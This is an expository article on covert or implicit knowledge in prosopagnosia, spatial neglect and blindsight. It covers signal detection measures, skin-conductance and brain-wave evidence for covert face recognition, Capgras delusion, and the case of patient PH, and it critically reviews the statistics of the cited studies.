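# Covert knowledge in prosopagnosia, neglect and blindsight, and the criteria for attributing implicit knowledge

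## Knowledge a person denies having, and how it is measured

Covert knowledge, or implicit knowledge, is information that affects a person's responses even though the person, when asked, does not report it or denies having it. Much of the evidence comes from three conditions that follow brain damage. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar faces. People with spatial neglect are unaware of things on one side, usually the left. People with blindsight respond correctly to stimuli in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing.

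Some people with prosopagnosia say a photographed face is unfamiliar, yet choose the correct name when an experimenter offers them two from the same occupation, such as "Reagan" and "Bush" (Block 1995, *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, citing work by Sergent and Poncet). A patient with neglect may fail to see a picture of a baseball flashed on the left, yet be quicker to recognise a baseball bat straight ahead (Rafal 2024, *Seeing without a Scene*). Two strokes left the blindsight patient TN clinically blind, without the use of his visual cortex on either side. De Gelder and colleagues (2008), in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, filmed him walking down a long corridor and steering around barriers. They had told him that the corridor was empty and that he would not need his cane, according to a teaching page from Hanover College.

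### The syndromes

Prosopagnosia can be acquired or developmental. Josephs and Josephs (2024), in *Prosopagnosia*, searched the Mayo Clinic's records from 2000 to early 2023 and found 336 patients with a probable or definite diagnosis. Of these, 326 had acquired the condition after early childhood, 235 through degenerative disease and 91 through other causes such as strokes, epilepsy and tumours. Focal lesions were most often in the right temporal and right occipital lobes. The fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain that runs between these lobes, matters most for recognising faces. Only ten patients had the developmental form, which is present from birth or early childhood without any known injury, but the clinic's records are a poor guide to how common this form is. The case report *Assessment of Developmental Prosopagnosia in an Individual with Tourette Syndrome* (2025) estimates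 that it affects 2–3% of the population, but cautions that researchers still dispute the diagnostic criteria. People born with the condition may also not know they have it, and one of the ten Mayo Clinic patients found out only at college.

Patients with acquired prosopagnosia usually know they have it. One man in the Mayo series could not recognise his wife's face in a grocery store, and another patient relied on smell and voice to tell people apart. Their eyesight may still be good. Block describes LH, a Harvard student who could no longer recognise even his mother after a car accident, and whose girlfriend began wearing a special ribbon so that he would know her. Given one photograph of a stranger, LH can pick out another of the same person from a set of five almost as well as other people can, despite changes of lighting, angle and expression. Neurologists call prosopagnosia associative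 when patients can match faces in this way but get no knowledge of the person from them, and apperceptive when patients cannot put the parts of a face together.

Spatial neglect is a failure to attend, respond or orient to things on the side opposite the brain damage. The Italian clinical recommendations *From evidence to action* (2026) put its prevalence at 38% after damage to the right hemisphere and 18% after damage to the left. Lesions in the parietal, temporal or frontal lobe can all produce it. Rafal describes a man ten days after a right parietal stroke. Rafal took off his shoes and walked up quietly on the man's left, and the man did not turn. When Rafal called his name, the man answered without looking at him. He also showed no interest in a dollar bill on his left, but turned to it briskly once Rafal had moved it to the right.

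Extinction is a narrower failure, in which the patient notices a stimulus on the affected side when it appears alone but misses it when another appears on the good side at the same time. Examiners test for it by wiggling a finger on the left, on the right or on both sides together. In *The neuroanatomy of visual extinction following right hemisphere brain damage*, Sperber, Wiesen and colleagues (2024) gave 108 patients ten trials of each kind within a week of a right-hemisphere stroke. All of them detected at least nine of the ten movements on the left alone. When both fingers moved, 42 patients missed at least one movement on the left, and those 42 missed 65% of them on average. Extinction was most closely associated with damage where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet. Blindness on the left cannot explain these misses, because the patients see a finger that moves there alone. When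 asked about a two-sided trial, they describe the item on the right and say there was nothing on the left.

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual (striate) cortex, which leaves a blind region on the opposite side of the visual field. Pöppel, Held and Frost first showed that people with such damage could locate stimuli in the blind region by guessing, and Weiskrantz and colleagues then named the ability (*A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, 2022). Some patients can also guess the direction of a movement or the orientation of a line, and can shape the hand correctly to grasp an object they say they cannot see. They typically say they saw nothing, although some at times report a feeling that something happened. The ability is uncommon. Gazzaniga, Fendrich and Wessinger (1994), in *Blindsight Reconsidered*, cite two group studies,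 of 20 and 25 patients, in which only about 20% showed any sign of it. Much of the early literature is based on two men, DB and GY. Researchers have long disputed whether even these two perceive without consciousness or have weak vision that they hesitate to call seeing.

### Direct and indirect measures

In a direct measure, the examiner asks the patient for the information itself. In the formal test at the Mayo Clinic, for example, the examiner shows the patient ten panels, each with one famous face among three, and asks them to point to the face they recognise. A score of eight or lower counts as abnormal. The patient does not have to name the face, since someone who cannot find a name may still know whose face it is.

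Researchers can use indirect measures to detect knowledge a person denies having, without asking the person about it. Common measures include reaction times, skin conductance responses (brief rises in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating), and priming, which is the effect of one item on the response to a later, related one.

A dissociation is a result in which one measure shows that a person has the information and another does not. In *Access to consciousness*, Schacter, McAndrews and Moscovitch (1988) describe a pattern they found across many kinds of patient. Patients do very badly on a task that calls directly on the impaired function but do well, sometimes as well as healthy people, on a task that draws on it indirectly.

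The baseball example shows how such a pattern supports an argument for covert knowledge. The patient denies that anything appeared on the left, yet recognizes the bat faster when the picture there was a baseball than when it was unrelated. The trials differ only in what appeared on the left, so some information about the identity of that picture must have influenced the response to the bat. The patient could not report this information, so it was covert. This last step assumes, among other things, that the question put to the patient fairly tested what the patient could have reported.

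The same reasoning applies to people without brain damage. Block describes healthy people who count the vowels in a list of words and afterwards cannot tell, even by guessing, which words were on it. Having seen "reason" on the list still makes them more likely to complete the stem "rea-" as "reason".

Blindsight fits the scheme less well because both measures are direct. The experimenter asks for the information itself, both when asking whether a line was vertical or horizontal and when asking whether anything appeared. The first question is a forced choice, in which the patient has to pick one of the given alternatives, while the second allows the patient to say no. A patient may say no because there was no signal, or because the signal was too weak to justify a yes.

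### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory separates these two reasons. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the method. In a yes-no task, a light appears on some trials and not on others. Saying yes when the light appeared is a hit, and saying yes when it did not is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the proportion of trials with a light that are hits, and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion of trials without a light that are false alarms.

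The theory treats each trial as giving the person some amount of internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial and is higher on average when there is a light. The person says yes when the evidence exceeds a criterion. Two quantities then describe the performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence with a light and without one. When d′ is zero, the person cannot tell whether a light is present. The response criterion, c, is zero when the person favors neither answer, negative when they lean towards yes, and positive when they lean towards no.

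Stanislaw and Todorov use the example of an observer with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, which gives d′ = 2.0 and c = −0.5. If the same observer demands two standard deviations more evidence before saying yes, the hit rate drops to 0.3085 and the false-alarm rate to 0.0062, with z values of −0.5 and −2.5. Sensitivity (d′) is still 2.0, so the observer's eyesight has not changed, but c has risen to 1.5 and the observer now denies seeing about 69% of the lights.

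A forced-choice task removes the effect of the observer's criterion for saying yes. The light appears in only one of two successive intervals, and the observer can compare them and pick the one with stronger evidence of a light. For d′ = 2.0, the theory predicts about 92% correct answers from cautious and lenient observers alike. So a patient who denies seeing most lights but "guesses" well may be using the same signal in both tasks. Gazzaniga and colleagues, following Campion, Latto and Smith, apply this reasoning to the clinical mapping of blind regions. The usual procedure counts only yes responses, so patients who stay silent when unsure will seem to have larger blind regions than they do.

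The formulas yield a pure measure of sensitivity only if the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread on both kinds of trial. Graded ratings can test this assumption, but yes-no data cannot. If a patient never says yes, both rates are zero and z is infinite, and most researchers enter d′ as 0 by convention. But a person with a very strict criterion would produce the same data as a person with no sensitivity, so the zero should not count as a finding that the information is absent.

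### Information, access, experience and confidence

A patient who says "I saw nothing" may lack the information, the access needed to report it, the experience of seeing, or confidence.

Block notes that the patient LH shows no covert knowledge of whose face he is looking at, although he does appear to have covert knowledge of its expression. LH may therefore lack the information about whose face it is. Evidence that a patient has covert knowledge of one property of a stimulus is not evidence that the patient has covert knowledge of its other properties.

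Block's terms for access and experience have become standard. A state is access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of these, so that animals without language can qualify, but he concedes that it is often the best practical guide. The information behind a guess in blindsight is not access-conscious in this sense, because the patient says "vertical" only when the experimenter has offered two options, and can reason from the answer only after hearing himself say it. Marcel made the same point with the example of a thirsty patient who would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Block accepts this example without taking it literally, since such patients probably could not make out a glass.

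Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block admits that it has no non-circular definition and points instead to examples such as seeing, hearing and being in pain. To show that access could occur without experience, he imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself, and who simply finds himself knowing that there is a horizontal line in his blind field while insisting that he does not see it. No known patient can do this. To illustrate experience without access, he describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, this person experienced the noise all along and gained access to it at noon. A sceptic can answer that the only evidence for the earlier experience comes from the person at noon, who by then has access to the noise.

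The same difficulty affects the real patients. Block openly assumes that they are right when they say they have no experience of the stimulus. But report is the usual test of access, so a denial is good evidence that the patient cannot access the information to answer. It is weaker evidence about experience, and how much weaker depends on whether one thinks people can have experiences they cannot report.

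Confidence is easy to confuse with all of these. In difficult perceptual tasks, healthy people often report low confidence while performing above chance, as Gazzaniga and colleagues point out, and nobody infers from this that they have a second, unconscious visual system. *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* (2021) shows how visual information can guide learning even when confidence is low. Macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side searched with their eyes for a hidden area, and a visual cue appeared when they found it. The cue helped them learn the location even when it appeared in the affected field, but they kept searching afterwards, whereas they stopped when it appeared in the intact field. The experimenters conclude that the monkeys were less sure of having found the target when the cue was in the affected field. A fainter cue might have the same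 effect on an animal with normal sight, so the behaviour is better evidence about confidence than about whether the monkeys saw anything.

### How the syndromes came to be studied together

For most of the history of neuropsychology, researchers defined a deficit by failure on a direct test. A patient who could not recollect recent events was amnesic, and one who could not recognise faces was prosopagnosic. According to Schacter (1990), in *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness*, few researchers asked whether such patients might still have some of the knowledge. Work on amnesia did most to change this. Milner, Corkin and Teuber reported in 1968 that the amnesic patient HM could learn new skills without remembering that he had practised them, and in the same year Warrington and Weiskrantz published the first of their studies showing priming in amnesic patients. By the mid-1980s,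 researchers had comparable findings for faces, and for words in people who had lost the ability to read at a glance. The 1988 chapter by Schacter and colleagues discussed all of these findings together with those from blindsight, neglect, aphasia and split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the hemispheres.

Gazzaniga's laboratory reported that a word or picture shown to one hemisphere of a split-brain patient could prime the other, but he and his colleagues withdrew the claim in 1994 because they could not reproduce it. Schacter defined implicit knowledge as knowledge that people express in a task "unintentionally and with little or no phenomenal awareness", a definition that fits some of the syndromes better than others. Priming meets both conditions, but a blindsight patient who guesses "vertical" is trying to answer the question, so the guess meets only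 the second.

To explain the common pattern, Schacter proposed a model in which separate modules process faces, words, space and so on, and a single conscious awareness system receives their output and passes it to the system that plans voluntary action. A module can influence behaviour without the awareness system, but the person becomes aware of its content only through that system. Damage to the awareness system should affect every domain at once, but some patients are unaware only of faces, so the model allows individual modules to lose their connection to it. Schacter also allowed for explanations without such a system, in which the patient has lost a specific kind of information that normally supports awareness within one domain.

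Farah objected to the disconnection account. If the module for faces or for space is intact and only its link to awareness is broken, covert performance should sometimes be as good as normal perception, but in the patients it never is. Block replied that the awareness system may do some of the processing itself, so performance suffers when that system is disconnected. This reply makes the model consistent with Farah's observation but harder to test. Damage to the module itself could also explain the observation, if the module were still partly working.

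## Skin responses to faces that patients cannot recognise

Researchers record skin conductance by taping two electrodes to the fingers of one hand, applying a small voltage and measuring the current. Ellis and Lewis (2001) report in *Capgras delusion* that the response to a photographed face peaks between one and five seconds after it appears, and that a familiar face normally produces a considerably larger peak than an unfamiliar one. College students who watched slides of 8 famous faces and 42 unfamiliar ones showed this difference without having to say or do anything. Researchers can therefore use the same procedure with patients who say that every face is new to them.

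### Bauer's test of LF

*Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia* (Bauer, 1984) reported the first demonstration, using a method adapted from the questioning of criminal suspects. In the guilty-knowledge test, an examiner reads out several possible answers to a question about the crime, such as five places where the thief might have hidden the money, and records the skin response to each. A suspect who repeatedly responds most to the right answer probably knows it, even while denying it, because someone who knew nothing about the crime would have no reason to respond that way.

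Bauer showed his patient LF, who had prosopagnosia, photographs of famous people and of LF's family. While LF looked at each face, he heard five names, one of them correct. Bauer recorded which name produced the largest skin response and asked LF which name was correct. By chance, either measure would pick out the correct name for one face in five. LF could not name the faces, and his choices among the five names were no better than chance, but his skin response was largest to the correct name much more often than chance.

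The comparison between LF's spoken choices and his skin responses is unusually fair because both scores came from the same faces and the same five names, with the same chance level. Comparing his ability to name a face with his skin response to it would have set a hard task against an easy one. LF also had to choose a name aloud each time, so caution about claiming to recognise anyone could not by itself make him fail. He could still have failed through discouragement, since someone who is sure he doesn't know the answer may pick a name without looking for a faint preference.

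### Responses to faces without names

Tranel and Damasio (1985), in *Knowledge without awareness*, left out the names and recorded responses to the faces alone. Their two patients had frequent and large skin responses to the faces of people they had once known but could no longer recognise, but not to the faces of strangers. Tranel and Damasio (1988), in *Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia*, compared four patients' skin responses with their ratings of each face's familiarity on a six-point scale. The ratings did not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar faces in any patient, but all four had more frequent and significantly larger skin responses to familiar faces.

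Bobes, Lopera and colleagues (2004), in *Brain potentials reflect residual face processing in a case of prosopagnosia*, adapted this procedure for a patient, FE, who had injured his head in 1983 and spent two weeks in a coma. When he woke, he could recognise his wife and children by their voices but not by their faces. Fifteen years later he recognised 1 of 50 family photographs and none of 8 celebrities. In the skin-conductance test he looked at 52 faces for two seconds each, with a circular border hiding the hair and clothes. Thirteen faces belonged to people he had known before the accident and 39 to strangers. His average response, as a proportion of his largest, was 0.21 for strangers and 0.41 for the people he knew best.

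That difference just missed significance when Bobes and colleagues included all the familiar faces. It became significant (p < .028) after they kept only the people whom FE had rated as very familiar on hearing their names, which left 7 familiar faces against 17 unfamiliar ones. The choice was reasonable, because a family friend's face should produce a weaker response in FE than his wife's face. But running a second test after a near miss raises the risk of a false positive, so FE's skin responses are weaker evidence than the same p-value from a single test would be.

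Healthy people can show the same effect. In *Covert face recognition without prosopagnosia*, Ellis, Young and Koenken (1993) showed each volunteer faces too briefly for that person to recognise them. Familiar faces still produced larger skin responses than unfamiliar ones. So the skin response may need less information than recognition does, even in an undamaged brain.

Eight people with prosopagnosia show the effect, counting LF, FE and the patients in Tranel and Damasio's two studies, or fewer if some patients took part in both. In 1991, Etcoff, Freeman and Cave did not find it in LH, the former Harvard student whose case Block describes. WS, a man with developmental prosopagnosia, also did not show it when his responses to famous faces were pooled. These counts cannot be used to estimate how common the effect is, because researchers study such patients one or a few at a time, and a laboratory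 has more reason to publish a striking dissociation than an unremarkable failure to recognise faces.

### Patients who recognise faces but lack the skin response

If the skin response differs from recognition only in requiring less information, damage to a single recognition system could explain every patient who shows the response to faces they cannot recognise. Mild damage would abolish recognition but leave enough information for the skin response, and worse damage would abolish both. On this view, no patient should recognise faces normally but lack the skin response.

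*Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (Tranel, Damasio and Damasio, 1995) describes four patients with damage on both sides of the brain to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. They identified familiar faces normally, but their skin responses to those faces were no larger than their responses to strangers. Patients with prosopagnosia from damage further back in the brain cannot identify familiar faces, but their skin responses to them are larger than their responses to strangers. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation, because each kind of damage spares what the other impairs.

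A similar loss occurs in Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor or replica has replaced someone, usually a person close to the patient. Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, describe DS, a 30-year-old man who developed the delusion after a head injury in a traffic accident. "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't," DS told them. He never took his parents for impostors on the telephone. Ellis and Young had proposed in 1990 that the delusion is a mirror image of prosopagnosia. In their account, the patient recognises the face but lacks the normal emotional response to it, and explains the strange experience by supposing that the person is somebody else. They predicted that such patients would not have larger skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones.

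*Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (Ellis and colleagues, 1997) compared five psychiatric patients who had the delusion with five other psychiatric patients and five members of the public. As predicted, both comparison groups responded more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, and the patients with the delusion did not. They responded normally to a repeated loud tone, so a general failure of the sweat response is an unlikely explanation.

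The measurements from DS are less clear. Hirstein and Ramachandran tested him three times over six weeks with photographs that included his parents. In the first session, his skin conductance responses averaged 0.12 microsiemens for seven familiar faces and 0.03 for eight unfamiliar ones. The averages were 0.64 and 0.55 in the second session, and 0.46 and 0.72 in the third, when the unfamiliar faces produced the larger response. None of these differences was significant. Five of the six students in the control group showed a significant difference, two of them with only three familiar faces. DS evidently lacked the robust effect that the students had, but the first session's fourfold difference came from only fifteen photographs, so its lack of significance is weak evidence that familiarity had no influence on him.

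A missing skin response cannot be the whole cause of the delusion, because patients with ventromedial frontal damage also lack it and do not take their relatives for impostors. Ellis and Lewis offer two explanations for this difference. Patients with Capgras delusion may have a second abnormality, in whatever process normally rejects absurd ideas. Alternatively, the frontal patients may still respond emotionally to a familiar face and lack only the later step that turns the response into sweat. Coltheart and Davies (2022), in *What is Capgras delusion*, think the weak response prompts the idea that a relative has been replaced, but agree that it is not enough to cause the delusion. Face recognition can also be impaired in Capgras delusion. JH, a patient described in *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome*, had the delusion with Lewy body dementia.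 He was impaired at judging which faces and voices were famous, and had little confidence in his judgements, although he did well with famous names.

The second of Ellis and Lewis's explanations limits what the double dissociation proves. The skin response is not just an easier test of the same ability, since people can lose it while recognising faces normally. Recognition and the skin response must each depend on something the other does not need. However, the frontal patients may have lost only the very end of the process. Bobes and colleagues cite evidence that ventromedial damage weakens skin responses to emotionally arousing stimuli in general. A brain could then have a single system for recognising faces, with one path from it to speech and another to the sweat glands, and damage to either path would produce the observed results. The double dissociation is therefore weak support for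 two separate ways of recognising a face. For the same reason, a patient without a skin response may still have recognised the face covertly.

The Capgras results help somewhat to locate the loss, because the normal response to tones places it before the final path to the sweat glands. Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, in *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices*, report a patient with normal skin responses to familiar faces but not to familiar voices, which suggests that the loss can be specific to one sense. They interpret the case as a Capgras delusion for voices.

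### Identity, familiarity or emotional value

A man's skin response to his wife's face could reflect information about who she is, a record that he has seen the face before, or his feelings about her. Experiments that compare relatives or celebrities with strangers cannot separate these possibilities, because both differ from strangers in all three respects.

Bauer's experiment is the best evidence that skin responses can reflect the identity of a face and not just its familiarity. LF knew every person whose face he saw, so familiarity with the face could not make one name stand out from the other four. His response had to depend on a match between that face and that name. This argument assumes that he knew the people with the wrong names equally well and that they mattered as much to him. Otherwise his wife's name might have produced the largest response whatever face he saw. The best safeguard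 is to use each name as the correct answer for one face and a wrong answer for another. Even then, the match could depend on a single remembered fact about the person, such as an occupation, if none of the other people named shared it.

The case for emotional value rests partly on WS, a 61-year-old who had had trouble with faces all his life. He looked at 15 famous faces mixed with 30 new ones. On average, ten people of about his age had modestly larger skin responses to the famous faces (d = 0.38), but WS did not. He had also rated his feelings about the celebrities from their names, and the lower his rating, the larger his skin response to the face tended to be (r = −0.61, p = .020). His experimenters concluded that he was covertly processing the emotional value of the faces and not their familiarity.

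That conclusion needs care because it rests on a correlation across a small number of faces in one patient, who had failed to show the main effect. It also does not rule out a role for identity. WS gave his ratings in response to names, so they reflected what he felt about particular people. If his skin responses to the faces followed those ratings, his brain must have distinguished one celebrity's face from another's before any feeling about the person could affect his skin, even if the responses themselves reflected only emotional value.

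FE's skin responses also correlated strongly with his ratings of how pleasant he found each person (ρ = 0.79 over 11 faces). His larger responses went with higher ratings, whereas WS's went with lower ones. But most of the people in FE's photographs were relatives whom he both liked and knew well, while those he knew less well or felt neutral about were family friends. Because affection and familiarity largely went together, his data cannot separate their effects.

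Bobes and colleagues tried to separate them by changing the question. They showed FE 14 pairs of faces, each a close relative beside a stranger, and went through the pairs four times with a different question each time. He chose the relative in 10 pairs when asked which face was more trustworthy, in 8 when asked whom he could recognise with confidence, in 9 when asked who seemed nicer, and in 12 when asked who seemed less unfamiliar. Twenty people who knew none of the faces performed at chance on all four questions. FE said afterwards that he had been guessing and that no face had felt familiar.

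Bobes and colleagues treat the results for trustworthiness and vague familiarity as above chance, and infer that structures for processing emotional or social cues mediate FE's covert recognition. They report a χ² of 4.86 for trustworthiness, but 10 choices out of 14, where chance predicts 7, give a χ² of 2.57 and a p-value of about .11, which is not significant. Only the familiarity result, 12 out of 14, is significantly above chance. The difference between 8 and 12 is not convincing either. Even if FE changed his choice on only four pairs, always in favour of the relative, a paired test gives p = .125. His choices show that he had some information about which faces he knew, but they are not good evidence that this information was emotional, or that the wording of the question determined whether he could use it.

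### The speed of FE's covert recognition

Electrodes on the scalp can show how soon the brain distinguishes a familiar face, whereas skin responses take seconds and are too slow for this. When a rare and significant stimulus appears in a series, the recordings usually contain a positive wave, the P300, which starts roughly a third to half a second after the stimulus. Renault and colleagues reported in 1989 that rare familiar faces produced a larger P300 than unfamiliar ones in PC, a patient with prosopagnosia who could not tell them apart. They thought the wave came later than normal, but they compared PC with healthy people who had done different tasks.

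Bobes and colleagues compared FE with his wife, who was a better control because she knew the same people. Both looked for familiar faces in a series that contained 16 members of FE's family and 84 strangers. She recognised all the relatives. FE classified every face as unfamiliar in two sessions a year apart, yet the relatives' faces produced a P300 both times. Nine volunteers who did not know the family showed no such difference between relatives and strangers, so it did not come from the lighting or some other feature of the photographs. In the second session, FE's brain responses to relatives and strangers diverged at about 425 milliseconds, compared with about 485 for his wife. She was the only control who knew the family, but the result counts against the idea that his covert recognition was a slow version of the normal process.

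The wave was also strongest towards the front of the head in FE, but towards the back in his wife. Frontal waves of this kind can occur without active attention to the stimulus, and Bobes and colleagues suggest that FE's came from the same emotional system as his skin responses. As a control, they also asked him to detect upside-down faces, which produced a normal P300, strongest towards the back. His brain injury had therefore not simply removed or displaced the usual wave.

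However, the same experiment weakens the emotional interpretation. Five healthy people of FE's age also looked for upside-down faces while photographs of their own relatives appeared in the series. As a group, their responses to the relatives were strongest over frontal and central parts of the head, and the size of the wave did not differ significantly from FE's at any electrode. Their responses were weak and variable, and one person showed no significant effect. But these people could recognise their relatives, so a frontal wave may occur whenever someone sees a familiar face without deciding whether it is familiar. If so, the wave does not identify a special route for covert recognition.

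### One route to recognition or two

Bauer explained LF's results by proposing two routes from the visual cortex to the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion and memory. The lower, ventral route identifies the face. The upper, dorsal route passes through the superior temporal sulcus, the inferior parietal lobe and the cingulate gyrus, and registers that the face is significant. Damage to the ventral route would cause prosopagnosia, but the dorsal route could still produce skin responses. Ellis and Young proposed that Capgras delusion results from the reverse pattern, in which the dorsal route is damaged and the ventral route is spared.

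Breen, Caine and Coltheart objected in 2000 that the dorsal pathway guides actions such as reaching and is not known to recognise objects or faces. In their model, all recognition takes place in the ventral route, where a seen face first activates a stored record of that face. One path then leads to knowledge of the person, and another leads through the amygdala to an emotional response. Damage to the first path produces prosopagnosia with skin responses, and damage to the second produces the pattern in Capgras delusion. The model explains both conditions as well as Bauer's does. It also better explains LF, whose responses depended on the right name, because a dorsal route that registered only significance could not match a face with a name.

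Schweinberger and Burton (2003), in *Covert recognition and the neural system for face processing*, go further towards a single mechanism. They discuss two studies, one of them an earlier experiment on FE by Bobes's group, and agree that covert and overt recognition have the same basis in those patients. Their analysis of published cases also indicates that covert recognition occurs only in patients who can still encode faces with some success. This is a problem for Bauer's independent dorsal route, which should keep working in some patients whose perception of faces has failed. FE fits the analysis, since he performed like healthy people when matching faces and judging their age and expression, and an early brain wave differed between faces and objects, as it does in other people.

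The case of MCG, described in *Face Recognition Deficits in a Patient With Alzheimer's Disease* (2020), complicates this. Turning faces upside down did not have its usual effect on the same early wave, a sign that she encoded their structure poorly. But a later wave linked to stored knowledge of people, the N400, suggested that her brain was processing whose faces they were. MCG may have kept the limited encoding that Schweinberger and Burton require, since a missing effect on one wave does not prove that encoding had failed completely.

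Schweinberger and Burton think the skin response depends on a partly different mechanism from the behavioural signs of covert recognition, such as the influence of an unrecognised face on how fast a patient classifies a name. The patient LF showed both, which at first suggested a common source. Ellis, Lewis and colleagues then tested BP, a woman with Capgras delusion, in *Automatic without autonomic responses to familiar faces*. Her skin responses did not distinguish familiar faces, but familiar faces affected her responses to names normally. Another patient, FE, showed roughly the reverse. He had skin responses to the faces of people he knew best but no sign of covert recognition in a behavioural test that used names. Neither case is decisive, because BP recognised faces consciously, so her behavioural results may have come from ordinary recognition, and FE's failure was on one task. Both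 results fit a model in which the path to emotional responses separates from the rest after the brain has matched the face to a stored record.

Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images*, report that researchers have largely lost interest in covert recognition since the 1980s and 1990s. Their experiment used no skin recordings, but it bears on whether prosopagnosia leaves an intact recognition system cut off from awareness. They showed Herschel, a 66-year-old man who had had two strokes, six photographs of each of ten famous people, one at a time. For six of these people, he recognised none of the photographs. When he then saw all the photographs of each person together, he identified three of those people, including King Charles and Paul McCartney. He never claimed to know any of the ten unfamiliar people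 whose photographs were mixed in.

Patients had shown the same kind of improvement before. PV, whom Sergent and Poncet studied, could not name any of eight faces until they told her that all eight people had the same occupation. She then named seven and gave biographical details of the eighth. Extra photographs or a hint about occupation should not restore recognition if the link to awareness were simply broken, but either could help a damaged system that sometimes falls just short of recognition. Herschel's improvement was unreliable, however. He recognised the array of photographs of the politician Priti Patel in the first session but not in the second, five weeks later. He also had unlimited time with the arrays and only three seconds with each single photograph, although he answered within about six seconds on average for the arrays he recognised.

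These results count against complete disconnection from awareness, but they don't settle whether emotional responses have a separate pathway. The model in which processing divides after a shared stage of recognition explains most of the evidence. In this model, a weakened signal can reach the emotional system even when it is too weak for the patient to recognise the face, and no second system that recognises faces independently is needed.

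## Patient PH and a simulated network that reproduces covert face recognition

A skin response shows that a face has affected a patient, but seldom what information about the person caused it. Behavioural tests can be more specific, because an experimenter can design a task in which one particular fact, such as a person's occupation, would help or hinder the patient's answer. Much of the best behavioural evidence comes from PH, a man who could no longer recognise faces after a head injury but still knew who people were when he read their names. Two groups later built computer models to explain results like his, but disagreed about what such patients have lost.

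### Direct tests of PH's recognition

PH said that faces did not look familiar, so his experimenters gave him forced choices to rule out the possibility that he was just being cautious. Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Viewpoint*, collect the results. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar face, PH chose the familiar one 51% of the time. Given a politician and a television personality of similar appearance, he picked out the politician in 55.6% of pairs. He scored 52% in a similar task with only ten faces, repeated twenty times. He also tried twice to say which faces belonged to members of the research team, and scored 50% and 56.25%. None of these scores differs significantly from the 50% expected from guessing.

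### Interference, matching, learning and priming

De Haan, Young and Newcombe (1987) asked PH to sort printed names by occupation, for example into politicians and pop stars. Each name appeared with a face that he did not need to look at, and he took longer when the face belonged to someone from the wrong category. This interference also occurred when the faces in the two categories looked alike, so it did not depend on politicians and pop stars tending to differ in age and hairstyle. PH must therefore have had some information about the occupations of these particular people, although he could not reliably pick out the politician when asked.

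In a second task, PH judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Like healthy people, he was faster when the person was familiar. The advantage appeared only when he had to match the internal features of the face, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. More distinctive hair or clearer photographs of the famous people don't seem to explain it, because they would probably have made him faster with external features too.

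PH also learned to associate faces with names or occupations, and did better with true pairings than with pairings that gave a face another person's name or occupation. Bruyer and colleagues had reported this advantage in another patient in 1983, and the task became the most widely used test of covert face recognition. The test is convincing only if the false names suit the faces as well as the true ones do, because anyone would find it harder to attach a young singer's name to an elderly politician's face.

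Young, Hellawell and De Haan (1988) tested for priming instead of interference. They showed a face and, half a second after it appeared, the printed name of someone else. In the related pairs, the two people were closely associated. In the first of four experiments, healthy people responded faster to the name after a related face, and a related name speeded their responses just as much. In the second, related faces also speeded PH's responses, although he could not recognise them.

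The third experiment showed that healthy people still have the effect when the same names recur in every condition. In the fourth, the experimenters could therefore compare PH's responses to identical names, so a difference between conditions could not come from some names being easier to read. There was no measurable difference between how much faces and names primed him, even though he could recognise the names but not the faces.

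That result is some evidence against Farah's objection to the idea that patients have lost only awareness, since she argued that covert performance is never as good as normal perception, but it is not a clear counterexample. The experiment found equal priming in one patient, but reaction times vary too much for a small experiment to rule out a modest difference. Priming can also be normal when perception is impaired, if a partial match between the face and a stored record is enough to produce the full effect.

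### Whether the direct tests were sensitive enough

The case for covert knowledge in PH depends on his failures in the forced-choice tests as much as on his successes elsewhere. Stone and Valentine think researchers have been too quick to accept such failures. They collected scores from ten patients with severe prosopagnosia who had tried to choose the familiar face from a pair. Nine scored above 50%, and the average was 55.5%. That average is significantly above chance in a one-tailed test (p < .04), which tests only for an average above 50%, but a two-tailed test gives a p-value of about .07. A test based only on the count, nine patients out of ten on the same side of chance, gives .02. One patient, NR, scored 75%, but the other nine still average 53%.

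The individual tests were often too short to detect such a slight ability. FE, the patient whose brain waves differed between relatives and strangers, chose correctly in 10 of 16 pairs in one such test. He would have needed 12 to be significantly above chance, and a patient with a true success rate of 60% would reach 12 only about one time in six. Stone and Valentine also pooled PH's results from four tests of judging occupation or membership of the research team, which averaged 53.5% (p = .051, one-tailed). This is weaker evidence than the ten-patient comparison, because it treats four tests of different lengths on one man as equal and independent.

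If the average of 55.5% is real, it corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2, a tenth of the observer's sensitivity in Stanislaw and Todorov's example. Even so little information could explain reliable effects on reaction time. Suppose that an unrelated face makes a patient 100 milliseconds slower on average than a related one, and that his reaction times have a standard deviation of 400 milliseconds. The difference would emerge clearly over six hundred trials, but someone who tried to tell from a single reaction time whether the face had been related would be right only about 55% of the time. A significant priming effect alongside a non-significant forced-choice result therefore does not show that the indirect test drew on more information. To show that, a researcher has to estimate how much information each measure carries per trial and compare the two.

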